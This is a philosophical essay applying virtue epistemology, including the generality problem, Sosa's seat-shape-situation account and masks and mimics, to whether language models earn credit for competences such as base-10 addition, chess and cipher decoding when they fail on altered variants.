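The child sellers earned credit for a skill that worked in trade and often failed outside it. A defender of language models can argue that models deserve credit on the same terms. Every competence has limits, so perhaps a model shouldn't be faulted for failing outside its training distribution, just as an archer isn't faulted for missing in a gale.

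Vetter and Jaster (2017) point out in *Dispositional accounts of abilities* that a person who can do a handstand keeps that general ability on a shaky boat, though she may lack the specific ability to do one there. The defender claims that a model given a base-9 sum likewise keeps its general ability to add, though it may lack the specific ability to do that sum.

But the defence works only if there is some principle for deciding which conditions count. Without one, an archer could explain away every miss, blaming one on the wind, another on the light and a third on the colour of the target.

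### A table of ten sums

Suppose a program stores ten base-10 sums with their answers, including 25 + 47 = 72, and prints nothing when it receives any other sum. Its success rate depends on which problems we count:

| Problems counted | Number of problems | Answered correctly (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 25 + 47 only | 1 | 100 |
| The ten stored sums | 10 | 100 |
| All sums of two two-digit numbers | 8,100 | 0.12 |

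If we may choose the conditions however we like, we can choose the second row and call the program perfectly competent. We could also call a program that always prints 89 perfectly competent, by choosing only the 70 pairs of two-digit numbers that add up to 89.

Both programs have something lasting inside them that produces the right answer and would produce it again, so their successes aren't flukes either. They are disposed to succeed in these conditions, and the problem is how the conditions were chosen.

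Philosophers call a closely related difficulty the generality problem. It arises for reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified if and only if it comes from a process that reliably leads to true beliefs. Conee and Feldman (1998), in *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism*, imagine Smith looking out of a window on a sunny afternoon and seeing a maple tree. The process that produces her belief can be described as vision, as relying on the shape of a leaf, or as classifying a tree behind a solid obstruction, the window pane. These types differ widely in reliability, so reliabilism does not determine whether Smith's belief is justified until its defenders specify which type matters.

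One can always find a narrower type. PhilPapers' *The generality problem for reliabilism* starts with visual perception, narrows it to visual perception under favourable conditions, and then adds "at this very place and time". A type that narrow includes little besides the belief in question.

Conee and Feldman require a solution to the generality problem to be principled, to give plausible verdicts, and to rely on reliability rather than another standard of good belief. They compare choosing a process type case by case to claiming that "the suitable type" of horse wins races, then using a list of winners to work out which type is suitable. Tying a model's competence to whichever problems it solved would be the same mistake.

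Very narrow types cause special trouble in arithmetic. If a type includes only processes that end in one particular belief, and that belief is a necessary truth, the type is perfectly reliable because the belief can't be false. A child who writes 72 after 25 + 47 because it is her lucky number would then be as reliable as a mathematician. Conee and Feldman give a similar example. Jones counts the notches on a leaf, divides by six and gets nine, which he superstitiously takes to be the magic number for elms, so he concludes that the tree is an elm. Only elms have leaves with that look, so on the narrowest description his process is perfectly reliable.

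Sosa's account is slightly better placed than simple reliabilism because it doesn't need to identify a single relevant type. Conee and Feldman observe that recognising a maple can manifest narrow and broad dispositions at once. Similarly, a correct base-10 sum could manifest both a competence in base-10 addition and a competence in addition. But Sosa still has to say which dispositions are competences. Michael Bishop has argued that every theory of justification needs a solution to the generality problem. Conee (2013) disputes this in *The specificity of the generality problem*. Even if Conee is right, a theory that defines competence by success under suitable conditions has to say which conditions are suitable.

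According to Sosa, whom Gómez Alonso quotes, how much of a competence someone has depends on her results over a "sufficient spread of possible shots". The program that always prints 89 fails this test because all 70 of its problems have the same answer. The table's ten stored sums are hardly a spread either. Base-10 addition passes easily because it covers millions of different sums, so crediting a model with it is much more reasonable than crediting the table with competence at its ten sums. But addition in any base also has a wide spread, so the test doesn't tell us which of these two competences to attribute to the model.

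### The training distribution has no edge

The defender wants to tie a model's competence to its training distribution, but the training text probably included some base-9 exercises. Those exercises were rare, so the defender must mean the common part of the distribution. Rarity is a matter of degree, and someone has to decide how common a task must be to count. If we draw that line by looking at where the model starts to fail, no failure can count against the claim that the model is competent on common tasks.

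One way to avoid this is to measure frequency first. McCoy and colleagues did this for ciphers by counting how often each shift appeared in a sample of web text. A boundary drawn from such counts is a claim about the model that could turn out to be wrong.

Another way is to keep the whole distribution and weight each problem by how often it occurs. Conee and Feldman adopt a standard like this from William Alston, who calls a type of process reliable if it would yield a high proportion of truths over a wide range of situations that we typically encounter. Suppose that one sum in a thousand is in base 9 and the rest are in base 10. A model that gets every base-10 sum right and 23.4 per cent of the base-9 sums, as GPT-4 did without a request for steps, would have an overall accuracy of

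0.999 × 100 + 0.001 × 23.4 ≈ 99.9 per cent.

By this standard, the model is highly reliable at addition, with no restriction to base 10. The failures still occur, but they are too rare to affect the average. The standard is fine for someone who wants to know how often the model makes mistakes in ordinary use, but much less useful for deciding whether the model can add in base 9. Conee and Feldman also find the word "typically" unclear. They ask who "we" are, and whether perception during space travel would still be atypical if space travel became common.

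### Conditions that a community cares about

Sosa holds that a disposition to succeed becomes a competence through a prior selection of shapes and situations, which reflects what people value. The review of his textbook in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews gives the example of a driver. We don't test her ability by asking how she would drive under water after a gallon of wine, because no community values good driving in that condition and place. According to *Sosa's Epistemology in Perspective*, he first set out this view in detail in 2010, when he addressed which of the potentially infinite combinations of seat, shape and situation deserve the name "competence".

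This handles the table of ten sums, because no community values correct answers to only those ten sums. It also supports the narrow attribution, because nearly everyone uses base 10. Programmers have a similar interest in base 16.

But communities usually care about more than one thing. A shopkeeper wants correct totals, while a mathematics teacher also wants pupils to understand carrying well enough to work in a new number base. Conee and Feldman raised this kind of objection to Sosa's early suggestion that the relevant types are those about which the believer's community can usefully generalise. Several types may be useful at once, so the suggestion doesn't select one.

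A community's values are also a poor basis for tying competence to a training distribution. People can value good driving on dry roads because they can recognize a dry road. Most users know little about what a model was trained on, and even researchers often can't inspect the training data. A community can hardly have selected "problems common in the training text" as a condition if its members can't tell which problems those are. It can select conditions that overlap with that one, such as shop prices or ordinary English sentences, and a defender should name those.

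Sosa doesn't always count reliable success in valued conditions as competence. He denies that the cyclist Lance Armstrong's disposition to win remained a competence once drugs had produced his shape, and he describes the baseball player Alex Rodriguez as having a "drug-derived seat". A model trained on the answers to a test before taking it seems a close parallel. It would succeed reliably at something people care about, but few would credit it with the ability the test was meant to measure. The reviewer doubts that drugs always cancel a competence, and suggests that it may depend on how a person uses the enhancement and how well it fits with her other abilities. By that reasoning, a model that learned a general method from the answers might deserve more credit than one that only memorized them.

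Gómez Alonso holds that a community's interests determine which competences we pick out and talk about, but don't create the underlying powers. This sensibly addresses the worry that a competence shouldn't depend on what other people value, since the model's dispositions are the same whether or not anyone is interested in base 10. On this reading, our interest in shop prices can make base-10 addition worth naming, but it can't turn a model that recalls sums into one that adds.

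### Conditions of selection and design

Other philosophers look to the history of a capacity instead of our present interests. Ruth Millikan argues in *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* (1984) that a trait's function is roughly what earlier instances of the trait did that explains why it survived. The heart's function is to pump blood because hearts survived by pumping blood. The relevant conditions are the ones we would have to mention to explain those past successes, and they needn't be common. Most sperm never reach an egg, for example, but the relevant conditions for sperm are still those in which some did.

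Peter Graham applied this idea to belief in *Epistemic Entitlement* (2012). On his view, a belief has a kind of justification when it comes from the normal working of a process whose function is to produce true beliefs reliably. The process must be reliable in the conditions where it acquired that function, but it need not be reliable elsewhere. If a demon deceived someone with false appearances, her perceptual beliefs would be false but could still have this justification, because her perception would be working normally.

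Training is similar enough to selection for the account to apply. It changes the weights in ways that make correct continuations more probable, and Millikan's theory covers learning as well as evolution. Users don't need to know the training history, just as eyes had a function long before anyone knew how they evolved. The conditions for a model's arithmetic would then be those in which training shaped it. Nearly all the sums in training were in base 10, so this seems to be the result the defender wanted.

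But not everything that was true during selection counts as a condition. Human hearts evolved in Africa, but a heart in Norway is still within its proper conditions, because Africa plays no part in explaining how a heart pumps. Similarly, whether a model's skill at addition is tied to base 10 depends on how the model adds, not just on whether most of its training sums were in base 10. If it represents numbers by their last digit in base 10, then base 10 is part of the explanation of its successes. If it carries at whatever base the prompt specifies, then base 10 was only the base it happened to learn in. The functional account gives a principled answer, but applying it requires knowing the mechanism, and researchers have only partial evidence about that.

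Selection can also leave it unclear what the function is. In a standard example, a frog snaps at small dark moving things, which in its habitat were nearly always flies. Philosophers disagree about whether the reflex's function is to catch flies or to catch small dark moving things. Likewise, if nearly all the sums in training were in base 10, we can ask whether training selected for adding or for adding in base 10, which is a new form of the generality problem.

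It is unclear whether training selected for correct answers on cipher tasks. The first stage rewards predicting text, which may favour a likely phrase such as "of their own" over the correct "of their owl". Later training that rewards correct answers gives a better reason to treat correctness as the function.

In *Warrant and Proper Function* (1993), Alvin Plantinga argues that a belief amounts to knowledge only if it comes from faculties that are working properly in the kind of environment they were designed for, following a plan that aims at truth and is likely to reach it. The designer may be God or evolution. He imagines a distant planet where elephants are invisible but emit radiation that makes human visitors believe a trumpet is sounding nearby. Even if a visitor's brain is working properly, this belief isn't knowledge, because the brain wasn't designed for that planet.

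A base-9 sum would be like that planet if developers had designed the model only for base 10, but they offer their models as general assistants and probably wouldn't list base 9 as an exclusion. Design therefore suggests wider conditions than selection does, and relative to those conditions the failures look like flaws in the product. Intending a model to work in base 9 doesn't make it competent there, and Plantinga's account avoids implying that it does by requiring that the plan be likely to succeed. His account is also hard to apply in detail, because developers design the training procedure, not the method of addition it produces.

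If a random number generator happened to produce exactly the same weights as GPT-4, the new model would give the same answers by the same steps. Both historical accounts have the strange consequence that there would be no conditions in which this model was meant to work, because it would have no history of selection or design. Sosa's account is based on what an agent is now disposed to do, so it seems better suited to crediting both models equally.

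### The user's purpose

Perhaps the conditions should depend on each user's purpose. A shopkeeper adding up prices doesn't need base 9, but someone writing a textbook chapter on number bases does. This would be practical because users generally know what they want a model for, even if they know nothing about its training.

Conee and Feldman criticise a related proposal by Mark Heller, who thinks that the context in which someone calls a process reliable determines which type of process is meant. They agree that this sometimes works. A man says he has three ways of starting his old car: rolling it downhill, jump-starting it, and praying before he turns the key. If he then jump-starts it and calls the process reliable, we know which type he means. Usually, though, a speaker has no particular type in mind, or has the wrong one. Jones sees Smith glimpse a bird in poor light and denies that Smith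 knows its species. But Smith recognised the bird by its song, which Jones hadn't considered. Whether Smith knows the species depends on how she identified the bird, not on what Jones was thinking.

Likewise, the shopkeeper's purpose can't determine whether a model added two prices or remembered their sum. If purpose set the conditions for credit, the same correct answer could be apt when the shopkeeper asked for it and not apt when the textbook writer did, even though the model had done the same thing both times. It makes more sense to say that the model has the same competence in both cases, and that this competence is good enough for the shopkeeper's job but not for the writer's.

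There is also a social reason not to let individual purposes decide. Sosa told Marshall that ordinary knowledge has to meet a minimum standard that all humans share, because people keep beliefs long after forgetting the evidence for them and pass them on to strangers. Someone who asks for directions needs to be able to count on a default level of reliability. Claims about models spread in a similar way. The shopkeeper may tell the textbook writer that a model "can add" without mentioning that she tested it only on prices. She could avoid the misunderstanding by adding "in base 10".

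### Whether a number base is a situation or part of the task

None of these proposals settles whether base 9 is a condition under which a model adds, as ice on the road is a condition under which someone drives, or part of the task itself. Wu and colleagues' notation, f_w(x) = y, does not distinguish the two, because w stands for any condition a researcher might vary.

A useful test of whether a change alters the task or only the conditions is whether it alters the correct answer. Ice makes it harder for a driver to stay on the road, but the road is still in the same place. Changing from base 10 to base 9 changes the correct answer to 25 + 47 from 72 to 73, so by this test the base is part of the task. Writing a base-10 sum in Bengali digits leaves the total the same, so an unfamiliar script is closer to a condition, like ice or poor light.

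A defender could object that base 9 is only another way of writing numbers, so a model that fails at it may be able to add but not handle the notation. In base 9, 25 and 47 are the numbers twenty-three and forty-three, and their sum, sixty-six, is written 73. The objection would be a fair description of a model that adds correctly once someone has converted the numbers for it. It is less convincing for column addition, where the number at which one carries is part of the procedure. A user who asks for a sum in base 9 also wants the numbers read and written correctly.

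The choice has large consequences for what we can credit to a model that succeeds only in base 10:

| How we classify the base | What the failure in base 9 amounts to | What the model can get credit for |
|---|---|---|
| A situation, like ice | An attempt in unsuitable conditions | Addition, which it can exercise only in base 10 |
| A variable within one task, addition | Failure at part of that task | At most base-10 addition |
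| What distinguishes one task from another | Failure at a different task | Base-10 addition |

Treating the base as a situation makes competence too easy to attribute. If the base can be a situation, it is hard to see why the digits can't be one too. We could then say that the table of ten sums is competent at addition, but is in an unsuitable situation whenever it is given an eleventh sum.

If the base is part of the task, we can still credit the model with base-10 addition. The remaining dispute is whether adding in different bases is one task or several. Everyday speech suggests several, or at least leaves the question open, since we say that a cashier can add without asking about base 9. In mathematics, treating column addition as one method that works in every base is more natural. I don't think either usage is mistaken, but "can add" is a larger claim in the mathematical sense, so moving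 to it from the everyday sense requires more evidence.

Chess and ciphers are clearer cases, because finding legal moves on unfamiliar boards is part of chess and recovering unlikely sentences is part of decoding. Tying competence at decoding to likely messages would also be awkward, because someone who receives a coded message may have no way to check whether it is likely before decoding it.

### Fake barns and safety

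Even when we have settled which conditions count, a success may owe something to luck if those conditions could easily have been absent. The usual example is a traveller who happens to look at the only real barn among barn façades. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Duncan Pritchard objects that the traveller's belief is true because of his good eyesight, so Sosa has to say that he knows it's a barn, when he obviously doesn't.

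Some philosophers accept that the traveller knows, while others deny that his belief is even apt. In experiments, people without philosophical training overwhelmingly said that someone in such a case knows. Sosa grants the traveller animal knowledge, but told Marshall that the traveller lacks "knowledge full well", because the match between appearance and reality is too accidental for him to take it for granted competently. According to *Sosa's Epistemology in Perspective*, Sosa had come to grant the traveller reflective knowledge too by 2021.

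Philosophers call a belief safe if it could not easily have been false. Sosa once thought that knowledge had to be safe, but he rejected this in 2007. One reason was that we might easily have been dreaming, in which case hardly any of our perceptual beliefs would be safe. His later position, which Comesaña calls much more subtle in *Sosa on Safety and Epistemic Frankfurt Cases*, keeps a limited requirement called SSS-safety, after seat, shape and situation. A belief is SSS-safe if it is true in all the close possibilities in which the person holds it through the same skill, in similar shape and in a similar situation. The traveller's belief is SSS-safe, provided that standing in front of a façade doesn't count as a similar situation.

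We can build a barn case for a model. Suppose a user submits a hundred sums, 99 labelled as base 9 and one as base 10, and the model ignores the labels and adds them all in base 10. It gets the base-10 sum right, and will do so again if the weights, the settings and the kind of problem stay the same, so on Sosa's view the answer can be apt. The model was lucky to get a problem that suited its method, but it did use the right method for that problem. Gemma, by contrast, got some base-8 sums right only because the two bases happened to give the same answer.

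The definition needs a small change before we can use it for arithmetic, because the belief that 25 + 47 is 72 could not have been false and so is SSS-safe however someone arrived at it. We should ask instead whether the model would give a correct answer if it tried again in similar conditions. A model at a temperature of 0 may well pass this test, while one that picks a wrong digit a tenth of the time won't, if "would" means every time. But the table of ten sums also passes. SSS-safety takes the suitable conditions as given, so we can't use it to decide which conditions those should be.

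Paterson and Hirvelä, in *Need knowing and acting be SSS-safe?*, argue that neither knowledge nor action has to meet this condition. The version they discuss requires that a person would succeed if she tried under certain specified pairs of shape and situation, with her seat held fixed. They object that two people may be able to manifest their competences in different pairs. For example, one archer might have learned to shoot on a windy coast and miss in still air because she always allows for wind, while another learned indoors and misses in wind. If the specified conditions include both wind and still air, neither archer meets the requirement, even when she shoots skilfully in the conditions she is used to. If they include only still air, the coastal archer fails it even when she shoots skilfully in wind.

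The suitable settings can also differ between models. Asking for step-by-step reasoning helped GPT-4 in base 9 and hurt it in base 8, and another model might show the opposite pattern. If so, a single list of suitable settings would be wrong for at least one of them.

A defender of Sosa could reply that we should judge each success by conditions similar to those in which it occurred, as the definition in *Sosa's Epistemology in Perspective* seems to allow. The coastal archer's hit in a wind would then be safe if she would also have hit in similar winds. This answers the example, but it lets the conditions follow each agent's strengths, which is how the table of ten sums got its perfect record. The defender therefore has to limit how narrow the conditions may be. Sosa's appeal to what a community values can supply that limit, because archers care about shooting in both wind and still air,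 while nobody cares about ten arbitrary sums.

*No Safe Haven for the Virtuous* raises a different objection. Some virtue epistemologists argue that anyone who believes the truth through ability thereby has a safe belief. The paper replies that their arguments establish a different kind of safety from the one we have in mind when we want our beliefs to be safe from error. The user with a hundred sums would probably agree, because 99 of her sums are in base 9, and it helps her little that the model would be right again on another base-10 sum.

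Sosa allows performers to take some things for granted. A basketball player in a lit gymnasium needn't know that the lights will stay on, and her shot is no worse if they nearly failed. But she has to consider her distance from the basket. The review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews asks what makes the lighting a background condition and the distance not. Whatever the answer, the familiarity of a problem seems more like the distance. It varies from question to question and can greatly affect the chance of success, so a model can't take it for granted.

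## What failure on a variant shows about success on the original

Even when we know which conditions are suitable, we still have to decide what a failure tells us about earlier successes. A critic who thinks that failing in base 9 defeats a model's claim to credit in base 10 could argue as follows:

1. A correct sum earns credit as addition only if it manifests a competence in addition.
2. A model with a competence in addition would also succeed in base 9.
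3. The model fails in base 9.
4. Therefore, the model has no competence in addition.
5. Therefore, its correct sums in base 10 came from something else and earn no credit as addition.

The argument is valid, because a model can't manifest a competence it doesn't have, so anyone who rejects the conclusion must reject a premise. But the conclusion is weaker than it sounds, because the "something else" might be luck, a remembered answer, or a competence in base-10 addition, and the model would deserve credit for that competence.

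### The premises

The premise about credit comes from Sosa's account, but it leaves open how reliable a competence must be. Vetter and Jaster point out that Usain Bolt is able to run 100 metres in his record time of 9.58 seconds, though he almost always fails when he tries. We set a low threshold for Bolt because the feat is at the limit of what anyone can do. Two-digit sums are routine, so his example is weak support for saying that GPT-4 had a competence in base 9 when it got only 23.4 per cent of the sums right.

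The claim that a competent model would also succeed in base 9 is false as stated, because even a competent agent can fail when it is in bad shape or a bad situation. A more accurate claim is that the model would usually succeed in suitable conditions. This still assumes that the competence includes adding in base 9, which depends on whether "addition" means the mathematician's operation, which is the same in any base, or the cashier's skill of adding in base 10. The corresponding claim about chess is much easier to defend.

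With that correction, the critic has to show that the model fails in *suitable* conditions, and a low score may not be enough. Millière and Rathkopf describe a dispute about sentences with nested clauses. Lakretz and colleagues found that people matched verbs to their subjects in such sentences better than language models did, but only the people had received instructions, training and feedback. When Lampinen put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better, even with deeper nesting.

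Harding and Sharadin, in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, also say that a failure counts only if the model was trying. In their non-mental sense of the word, a model tries to add when the best explanation of its output is that the output was directed at adding. One way to check is to see whether the answer changes with relevant changes to the problem but not with irrelevant ones. If the question is 23 + 34, changing 23 to 24 should change the answer, but writing "plus" in place of the symbol should not. Suppose a user tells a model to answer 57 whatever the question, and then asks for 23 + 34. The answer is correct, but it would be the same for any other numbers, so the model wasn't adding.

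On this account, a model has a capability if, under some background conditions, it reliably succeeds when it tries. The model is its weights and architecture, and the prompt and sampling settings are part of the background conditions. This is close to Sosa's definition of a competence, with the weights as what he calls the seat.

Gemma's success rate on base-8 sums changes a lot if we count only the cases where it tried to use base 8. When the right-hand digits added up to 10 or more, Gemma did what base 8 requires in 14 cases out of 100 and gave the plain base-10 sum in 83. If we treat those 83 answers as attempts at base-10 addition, only 17 attempts at base 8 remain, and 14 of them, or 82 per cent, were right. When the digits added up to 8 or 9, the same calculation gives 16 out of 32, or 50 per cent.

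Harding and Sharadin's advice to be cautious when a model tries on only a narrow range of problems seems right here. Any pupil would have a perfect record if we dismissed all her wrong answers as not real attempts. Recognising that a problem requires base 8 is also arguably part of being able to add in base 8.

### Absence and evidence of absence

A critic who cites failure on a variant might be making either of two claims. The first is that a model that fails the variant lacks the competence by definition. If being able to add includes adding in base 9, then a model that usually fails at base-9 addition in suitable conditions lacks that ability, however it works internally. The second is that the failure is evidence that the model lacks the competence, though this evidence can mislead. Nearly all real tests support only the second claim, because experimenters can seldom be sure that the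 conditions were suitable.

If a model lacks the competence to add, its base-10 answers never deserved credit as addition. But if failure on a variant is only evidence that the competence is missing, the model may still have it, and we may lose our grounds for giving its answers credit they deserve.

How strong the evidence is depends on how likely the failure would be if the model were competent. Suppose we start out 80 per cent confident that a model can add in any base. We think that a model without this competence would fail a base-9 test 95 per cent of the time. A competent one would fail 20 per cent of the time, because of an unclear prompt or too little room to reason. After a failure, our confidence should be

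(0.8 × 0.2) / (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.95) ≈ 46 per cent.

If the experimenters had first improved the conditions so that a competent model would fail only 2 per cent of the time, the same failure would have reduced our confidence to about 8 per cent. These figures are invented, but they show why it is worth checking that a model has understood the question and has room to answer.

Cappelen and Dever (2025) warn in *Going Whole Hog* against reading too much into failures. They accuse many sceptics of a "Performance–Existence Fallacy", treating poor performance as evidence that a system lacks linguistic or cognitive capacities. Children make things up, ignore questions and contradict themselves, yet nobody doubts that they have minds. Aliens with perfect recall would be unfair to decide that we had no minds just because we forget most of what happened two years ago.

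Cappelen and Dever defend the view that ChatGPT is a complete linguistic and cognitive agent. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) treats them as an exception, because most writers in the debate argue about only one mental capacity or a few. The comparison with children works well for their broad claim, but less well for claims about a particular competence. An eight-year-old who gets division problems wrong still has a mind, but her wrong answers are good evidence that she can't divide.

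They accept that a system lacks a capacity if it fails too often, just as a runner who never finishes a mile in under ten minutes can't be of Olympic standard. But they insist that the threshold must be one that people meet. On some altered tasks, people met a much higher threshold than the models did. For example, people solved most of the altered riddles, while Claude Opus 4.6 solved fewer than a third.

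Cappelen and Dever also discuss errors that are too wild rather than too numerous. Someone who thinks the capital of Missouri is St. Louis has made an ordinary mistake, but someone who answers "Only on Tuesdays" when asked for the capital doesn't seem to have understood the question. An innocent explanation can remove that doubt, such as the person thinking the question was about their yoga class.

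Cappelen and Dever look for similar explanations of models' errors. In a well-known puzzle, a farmer has to ferry a fox, a chicken and a bag of grain across a river in a boat that holds only one of them at a time. When they made the boat big enough for everything, ChatGPT still gave the usual series of crossings. When they told it to read carefully and not to assume that it knew the puzzle, it put everything in the boat at once.

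The warning didn't mention the boat, so this is good evidence that ChatGPT could use the changed condition. But this is only one puzzle, and such help doesn't always work so well. In another version, the grain would eat the fox if the farmer left them together, which makes the puzzle unsolvable. ChatGPT kept changing its plan as Cappelen and Dever pointed out mistakes, but never concluded that there was no solution. In the larger test by Yan and colleagues, asking o1 to read the problems literally helped only modestly.

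### Masks and mimics

Philosophers have names for the ways behaviour can misrepresent a disposition. A mask keeps a disposition from showing, as packing does when it stops a fragile glass from breaking. A mimic produces the behaviour without the disposition. Vetter and Jaster describe a concrete block attached to an explosive that goes off if anyone strikes the block. The block would break if struck, but it isn't fragile.

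A model might fail on a variant because something masks a competence it has, or succeed on the original because something mimics a competence it lacks. Millière and Rathkopf therefore regard both successes and failures as defeasible evidence, which further findings can overturn.

A small reasoning budget is the simplest mask of a capability. Millière and Rathkopf describe an experimental model that can refine its internal state many times before it answers. It was asked to complete a sentence about someone who needed larger jars for glow sticks because something was too big. After a few rounds it favoured "jars", and after more rounds it favoured the correct answer, "glow sticks", although its weights hadn't changed. Harding and Sharadin discuss a mask that developers add on purpose, a filter that blocks harmful outputs. A model behind a perfect filter can still produce such outputs, but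 they never reach a user.

Obstacles can also come from inside the model. Millière and Rathkopf cite work by Nanda and colleagues on a network trained on modular addition, in which numbers start again from 0 at a fixed limit, as hours do on a clock. The network developed a general method while it still held memorised answers, and those answers interfered with its performance on new problems until further training removed them.

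Millière and Rathkopf count this as a competence that interference had hidden. That is less clear on Sosa's account, because the memorised answers were in the weights and so belonged to the network's seat. If no change in shape or situation would have stopped them from interfering, the network wasn't yet disposed to succeed, even though it had the main thing it needed. ChatGPT's trouble with the large boat is more like a mask, because one sentence in the prompt removed it.

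Some help changes a disposition instead of revealing it. Vetter and Jaster mention a dead wire with a device that would switch it on if anyone touched it. The wire would conduct electricity when touched, but it isn't live until then. The sixteen worked examples may likewise have changed what GPT-4 could do in base 9 instead of revealing what it could already do.

Harding and Sharadin's example of a mimic is Kevin, who correctly separates Ming vases from forgeries. He may have memorised the labels of these particular vases, or he may be sorting them by condition, if the forgeries in this collection happen to be the battered ones. An experimenter could check by giving him vases he has never seen, including some forgeries in good condition. In general, an experimenter can expose a mimic by changing whatever it relies on. Exposing a mask requires removing the obstacle without supplying the skill.

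A model can be competent at a task even if it uses a method that people don't. Millière and Rathkopf call it mechanistic chauvinism to assume otherwise. A network with its own general algorithm for addition would be competent however strange the algorithm looked to us. Adding more memorised sums to a lookup table would not make it any more competent.

### What the narrow attribution can survive

A defender can accept much of the critic's argument. If a model fails in base 9 under suitable conditions, we should no longer say that it can add in general, only that it can add in base 10. The critic's second premise would be false of this narrower competence, because nobody expects it to produce correct sums in base 9.

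Cappelen and Dever discuss a case in which this reply is clearly right. Berglund and colleagues found that GPT-4 correctly answered questions such as "Who is Tom Cruise's mother?" 79 per cent of the time, but reverse questions, which start from the mother's name, only 33 per cent of the time. Being unable to recall who Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son is doesn't mean that naming her as Tom Cruise's mother was luck. People probably have some of the same trouble, since they think more often about the actor than about his mother.

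John Greco, another leading virtue epistemologist, defines abilities in a way that suits the defender. In a passage that Vetter and Jaster quote, he says that someone has an ability, relative to certain conditions and an environment, if she has a high rate of success across the close possibilities in which she is in those conditions and that environment. On this definition, every ability is narrow to some extent.

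Harding and Sharadin likewise distinguish a generic ability from a specific one, which a model has only in the setting where people use it. They suggest that if Kevin worked for an auctioneer who handled only vases Kevin had seen before, he would have the specific ability to detect forgeries there, though he lacks the generic one. On Sosa's account, this credits Kevin with too much. His verdicts at the auction house would be reliable and useful, but they would manifest his memory for vases, so he would deserve credit for recognizing the vases but not for detecting forgeries.

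Ólafsson (2025), in *Trust, Testimony, and Transmission*, applies Sosa's division of competence into seat, shape and situation to language models. He counts correct configuration as a model's shape and good data as part of its situation, and concludes that models can have a complete competence within a limited domain. But he writes as if models search their training data when they answer. In ordinary use they answer from their weights alone, so training data is part of how the seat, or underlying skill, was formed, as lessons are for a driver.

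He also answers the objection that models can't be competent at finding the truth because their function is to produce plausible text. He replies that perception's function is to help animals survive, yet it reliably informs them about their surroundings. This is a good reply when the plausible answer is usually the true one, but it doesn't help with coded messages that have improbable answers, where GPT-4 often produced plausible words instead of the correct ones.

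Ólafsson denies that current models have reflective knowledge, because they can't tell when something is wrong with their configuration or data. GPT-4 tends to rate questions as very easy just after getting them wrong, which is consistent with his view. But this tendency concerns the model's judgment of its own reliability, so it doesn't count against the narrow attribution.

### Failures that reach the narrow attribution

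The critic can reply that some failures also count against the narrow attribution, because they show how the model got the familiar answers. Harding and Sharadin describe a clear example from 2019 involving BERT, an early language model from Google. BERT scored well on standard tests of whether one statement follows from others, but McCoy and colleagues found that three simple shortcuts could explain most of its success. One was to say yes whenever the statements shared enough words, which would mean that "the cat chased the dog" follows from "the dog chased the cat". BERT did worse on examples the researchers wrote to make the shortcuts give the wrong answer.

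These examples required the same judgment as the standard tests, so the only narrower competence that could still be credited was the ability to judge pairs on which the shortcuts happened to work. The errors were more informative than the drop in accuracy because the shortcuts explained both the failures and the successes, while an ability to reason would have explained only the successes.

When the boat drifted instead of sailing, o1 kept the old answer. By Harding and Sharadin's test of trying, its answer to the original problem therefore wasn't directed at solving the problem as stated. But models generally cope well with new numbers, so o1 would probably pass the test if only the speeds changed. That supports the view that o1 has a narrow competence in solving standard sailing problems.

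Evidence that a model recalled an answer doesn't always count against crediting it with competence. In *Defining Knowledge*, Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024) set out several definitions of knowledge for language models, including one based on virtue. That definition requires that the answer be true, that the model believe it, and that the cause of the belief be "motivated only by truthfulness". They suggest that researchers might test for this by looking inside a model and distinguishing the mechanism for recalling facts from the one for guessing. Recall is the competence we want when we ask for the capital of Germany, since nobody can work out the answer from the question, but it isn't the competence we mean to credit when a model gives the right answer to a sum.

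*Turing Test as an Epistemological Trap* (Zharov, 2026) sets a stricter standard. It holds that knowledge requires character traits such as honesty and love of truth, and that imitating them isn't enough. This standard would deny models knowledge in both base 10 and base 9, so it can't help us choose between the broad and narrow attributions.

### The cases side by side

The table covers the models that the experimenters tested, and stronger ones might earn broader attributions.

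| Case | What changed | What the errors look like | What restores success | Which attribution survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | The base | Gemma: mostly correct base-10 sums | GPT-4: one worked example in base 8, but many for most of the gain in base 9 | Base-10 addition, and for GPT-4 probably base 8 too |
| Chess on random boards | The position | Illegal moves, many of them ignoring an attack on the king | GPT-5: more reasoning, though not completely | GPT-5: the rules of movement, with a weakness in dealing with check |
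| Ciphers | The shift, or how likely the answer is | GPT-4: likely words in place of the correct ones | Running code | GPT-4: decoding at common shifts, with help from familiar words |
| Letter strings | The order of the alphabet | A return to the ordinary alphabet, a wrong step, or another valid rule | GPT-4: running code, for some kinds of puzzle | Finding some simple rules, with analogy in general still in dispute |
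| Word problems and riddles | One condition, or the trick | The usual method, or a trick where there is none | Warnings and assurances, in part | Standard problems of the same type, unless the model recalled the answer |
| Child sellers | The setting, from a sale to an exercise | Garbled school routines | Nothing the researchers tried | Arithmetic in trade |

The size of the drop in accuracy is a poor guide to the last column. The child sellers did far worse on school exercises than at their stalls, but the evidence for their narrow competence is among the strongest, because researchers know a good deal about how they worked out their prices. Success on a riddle that a model may have memorised is weaker evidence of competence, even if the model solves it every time.

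### Partial credit

Many successes have several causes, and Greco ties credit for a success to what explains it. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents his view, to know something is to believe the truth because of one's ability, and what we cite after "because" depends on what is unusual and what interests us. If a tiger wanders into an apartment building's lobby and people panic, we say that the tiger caused the panic. People's fear of tigers was also necessary, but we don't mention it because it is normal.

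When GPT-4 wrote out its steps at a shift of 13, it gave the right answer for 70 of 100 common strings and 26 of 100 rare ones. Decoding can partly explain its success on the common strings, even if we can't divide that success into a share due to decoding and a share due to familiarity. The ratio of the two scores, 26/70 or about 37 per cent, doesn't measure decoding's share, because decoding and familiarity probably worked together in many cases. An expectation of ordinary words couldn't have picked out "mariner" without some correctly decoded letters, and a few wrong letters would have spoiled the answer without that expectation.

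On Greco's view, which factor gets credit for the model's success may also depend on who is asking. Someone who only wants to read the message will credit the decoding, because any reader expects ordinary words. A researcher comparing common strings with rare ones will credit the expectation of ordinary words, because it explains the difference in the model's performance. Greco accepts that the same words can therefore attribute knowledge truly in one context and falsely in another. This is awkward if credit is meant to record how the model got its answer, which doesn't depend on who asks. It seems better to report how much the answer depended on each factor and let people decide which matters to them.

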